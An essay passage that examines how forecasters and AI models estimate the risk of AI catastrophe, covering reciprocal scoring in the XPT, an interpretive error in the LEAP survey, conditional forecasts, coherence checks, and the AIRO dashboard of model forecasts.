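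In a second study, two separate teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But without any new policy, the forecasters' combined median for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Although the teams never spoke, their close agreement did not rule out a large shared error, in this case an optimistic one.

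Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports typically differed from their beliefs by about 15%, which is very small compared with an eightfold disagreement.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and say it deserves credit only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or predicts things that can be measured. They recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one.

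### The best predictors in the XPT were less worried

The XPT used this pairing. Participants gave their own forecasts for 2100 and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Only these predictions counted towards the reciprocal score, so nobody had to change their own forecasts to score well. The table compares the medians Hadshar reports for all participants with those for the top fifth by reciprocal score.

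| Outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters | All experts | Best-scoring experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts, and so had the best reciprocal scores, were less worried. Pooling only their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI gives about 0.15% to 0.16%, depending on the pooling rule, while pooling the full groups' medians gives 1.1% to 1.7%. If reciprocal scores do identify better forecasters, this is among the strongest evidence that the risk is low.

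The expert figures come from only five people, so each median is one person's answer. If a fifth of all AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.24% or less, five experts picked at random would have a median that low about 6% of the time. Luck is therefore not the most natural explanation for such a low median, but 0.24% is a very rough figure.

A more serious problem is that superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and were no better at predicting those of experts. Hadshar suggests that their lead may reflect how often they discuss forecasts with one another rather than greater general accuracy.

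The score could also have rewarded people for holding common opinions. If one participant puts extinction at 5%, another puts it at 0.4%, and both assume that superforecasters think as they do, the first misses the superforecasters' median by a factor of 13 and the second gets it almost exactly right. Both used the same lazy method, so the difference in their scores isn't evidence that either knows more about AI.

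Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts. That is a reason to doubt how carefully the believers listened during months of discussion, but they could misjudge what superforecasters believe and still be right about what AI will do.

But projection can't easily explain the whole pattern. It should have favoured participants whose own estimates were close to the medians they had to predict, which were 0.38% and 3%. Yet the best scorers' medians, 0.088% and 0.24%, are below both. Perhaps people who think hard about others' reasoning arrive at lower estimates. Or perhaps the scoring penalised very low answers too lightly. In percentage points, when the answer is 0.38%, the error from predicting 0.088% is about a ninth of the error from predicting 3%.

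Researchers could use existing data to check whether, among participants who gave similar estimates of extinction risk from AI, those with better reciprocal scores also did better on the 38 questions with known answers. Comparing people with similar views would remove most of the advantage of holding a popular view.

### Asking what a later panel will say

Some questions, such as "Was AI progress rapid?", have no clear answer even after the forecast date. Organisers can make such a question scorable by asking forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will say about it in, for example, 2030. Those experts will know far more than anyone does now, although they may still share a bias.

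LEAP used this method in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The original report presented the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress.

A share of panelists isn't a probability, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains. Suppose an expert does give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert should state the average share they expect:

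0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The error could matter a lot in the other direction. If the same expert had answered 23%, that would imply they gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but we can't tell from the correction what respondents meant by their answers. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Many others probably just gave the probability of the "rapid" scenario, in which case the report's original wording would happen to be right for them.

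The mistake affects any calculation that weights the panel's risk forecasts by these shares, including the one behind the rough range of 4% to 8% for AI catastrophe by 2100. A better figure is the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 without assuming any particular speed of progress.

Karger, the institute's research director, defended asking people to predict the panel's answers. Karger argued that someone stubborn may call progress rapid whatever happens, but can still be rewarded for accurately predicting what everyone else will say. That is a good argument for including such questions, but the answers don't replace people's own beliefs, and titotal sensibly suggests asking for both.

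### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The most useful ones here come from the LEAP experts, whose median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If two people accept both figures and disagree only about how fast AI will progress, events by 2030 should settle much of their disagreement.

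Disagreement about speed alone can produce at most a fivefold gap between people who accept 2% and 10% as the lowest and highest possibilities, because their overall estimates must fall between those figures. The XPT medians for AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 5.6. The 2023 groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill most of humanity differed by a factor of 32, so those groups must also have disagreed about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

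The scenarios may be part of the difficulty. One reader of titotal's post objected that even LEAP's "slow" future includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. People who expect less progress than that have no scenario that matches their view.

Conditional forecasts are more useful for checking forecasters when researchers can test the conditions soon. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on research tasks by 2027. If AI does match them, others will soon be able to compare the high and low estimates with what happens.

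In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A laboratory can easily check that condition by running the test. Checking the risk estimate is much harder, because it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

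A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the effect of a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an economy that is already failing when voters change the government. Forecasters could rightly expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, without thinking that the opposition would cause it. Similarly, LEAP's figures don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Rapid progress may be more likely where companies are racing and governments are weak, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves.

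### Do the numbers fit together?

Probabilities must obey simple rules. The chance of human extinction from AI can't exceed the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed the chance of one by 2100. Someone whose estimates break these rules has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is.

Conditional forecasts allow a more demanding check, because an overall estimate has to be a weighted average of the estimates under each scenario. If w is the weight on rapid progress, and the rest goes to slow progress, then

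overall = w × rapid + (1 − w) × slow

The table shows the weight implied by LEAP's median expert forecasts from 2026. The weight should be similar in every row because all the scenarios describe progress up to 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall | Implied weight on rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

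The weights are fairly consistent. The higher weight for 2100 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the calculation leaves out moderate progress. Experts may think moderate progress is almost as dangerous as rapid progress in the long run, but not by 2030.

Medians can look inconsistent even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people each give a 1% chance of extinction from a single cause, but each names a different cause and rules out the other two. The median for each cause is zero, while the median for extinction overall is 1%. This may be why XPT superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, while their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.47%. Organisers should therefore check each person's answers for consistency before pooling them.

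An optimist who puts the risk at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 25% can both pass every coherence check, so passing is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The checks can still identify people who answered carelessly or misread a question, and a panel can apply them equally to optimists and pessimists.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now forecast well enough to be taken seriously, so they could provide an outside opinion when human camps disagree. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. The research group Epoch AI notes that the answers therefore can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from databases of things such as share prices, and others from prediction markets.

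Superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above their median on market questions.

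In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table shows the launch figures beside human medians.

| AI catastrophe by | AIRO, 2026 | LEAP experts, 2026 | XPT experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
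|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The AI medians are very close to those of the XPT's experts and well above those of its superforecasters. The four models disagreed somewhat, which the medians don't show. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a fivefold range that is nearly as wide as the gap between the XPT's two groups.

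The models' agreement with the experts may not be independent evidence, because the models may simply have read what the experts said. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, and the XPT's results are easy to find online. The models also list their main sources, so researchers could check how often the models relied on human estimates of the same risk. A stronger test would be to block access to those estimates and measure how much the forecasts change.

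### Are AI models free of human temperament?

A high score on the Life Orientation Test would mean little for an AI model, which has no marriage or career to feel hopeful about. But the model learned about AI risk from human writing, and people who are very worried or very dismissive probably write more about it than people in the middle. Developers then train the model further, which may affect how alarming it makes AI sound. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four of AIRO's models, so the panel reflects the choices of two companies.

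Byun and Wilder found that AI models tend to share people's errors. For example, Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in November. Adding AI models to a human panel wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

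Models can also make similar errors. If the errors of four equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent models would. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, but four models trained on the same web pages are unlikely to produce four independent forecasts.

On market questions, a model can get an excellent score by matching a good price supplied with the question. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the supplied price. For AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalent to a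 market price is the human estimates that the models would be checking.

### Does skill on short questions carry over?

ForecastBench can rank a new system within 50 days, so its evidence comes largely from questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, and that they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. These objections are fair when comparing people with machines, but for AI catastrophe it matters more that both earned their records on the wrong kind of question. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* notes that short-range forecasters usually start from a base rate, and that existential risks often have none.

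Skill on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. This is a reason for caution about AIRO's own conditional forecasts, including one in which the models' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 if AI capabilities in March 2027 were well above their forecasts.

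The institute is trying to measure conditional skill with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the growth of civilizations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, or change one thing and see what difference it makes. Replays also let them estimate the true probability of a disaster, which nobody can observe directly. If a civilization collapses in 1% of replays, its risk of collapse is about 1%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both plainly wrong. Researchers could test whether optimistic and pessimistic forecasters err in opposite directions on rare disasters in the game, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than the world.

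The next evidence from real events will come in 2030, when more of the XPT's questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over a year or two are also accurate over five to eight. Even if they are, their record will cover only eight of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100, and if they aren't, there will be little reason to trust anyone's short-range record on a question about 2100.
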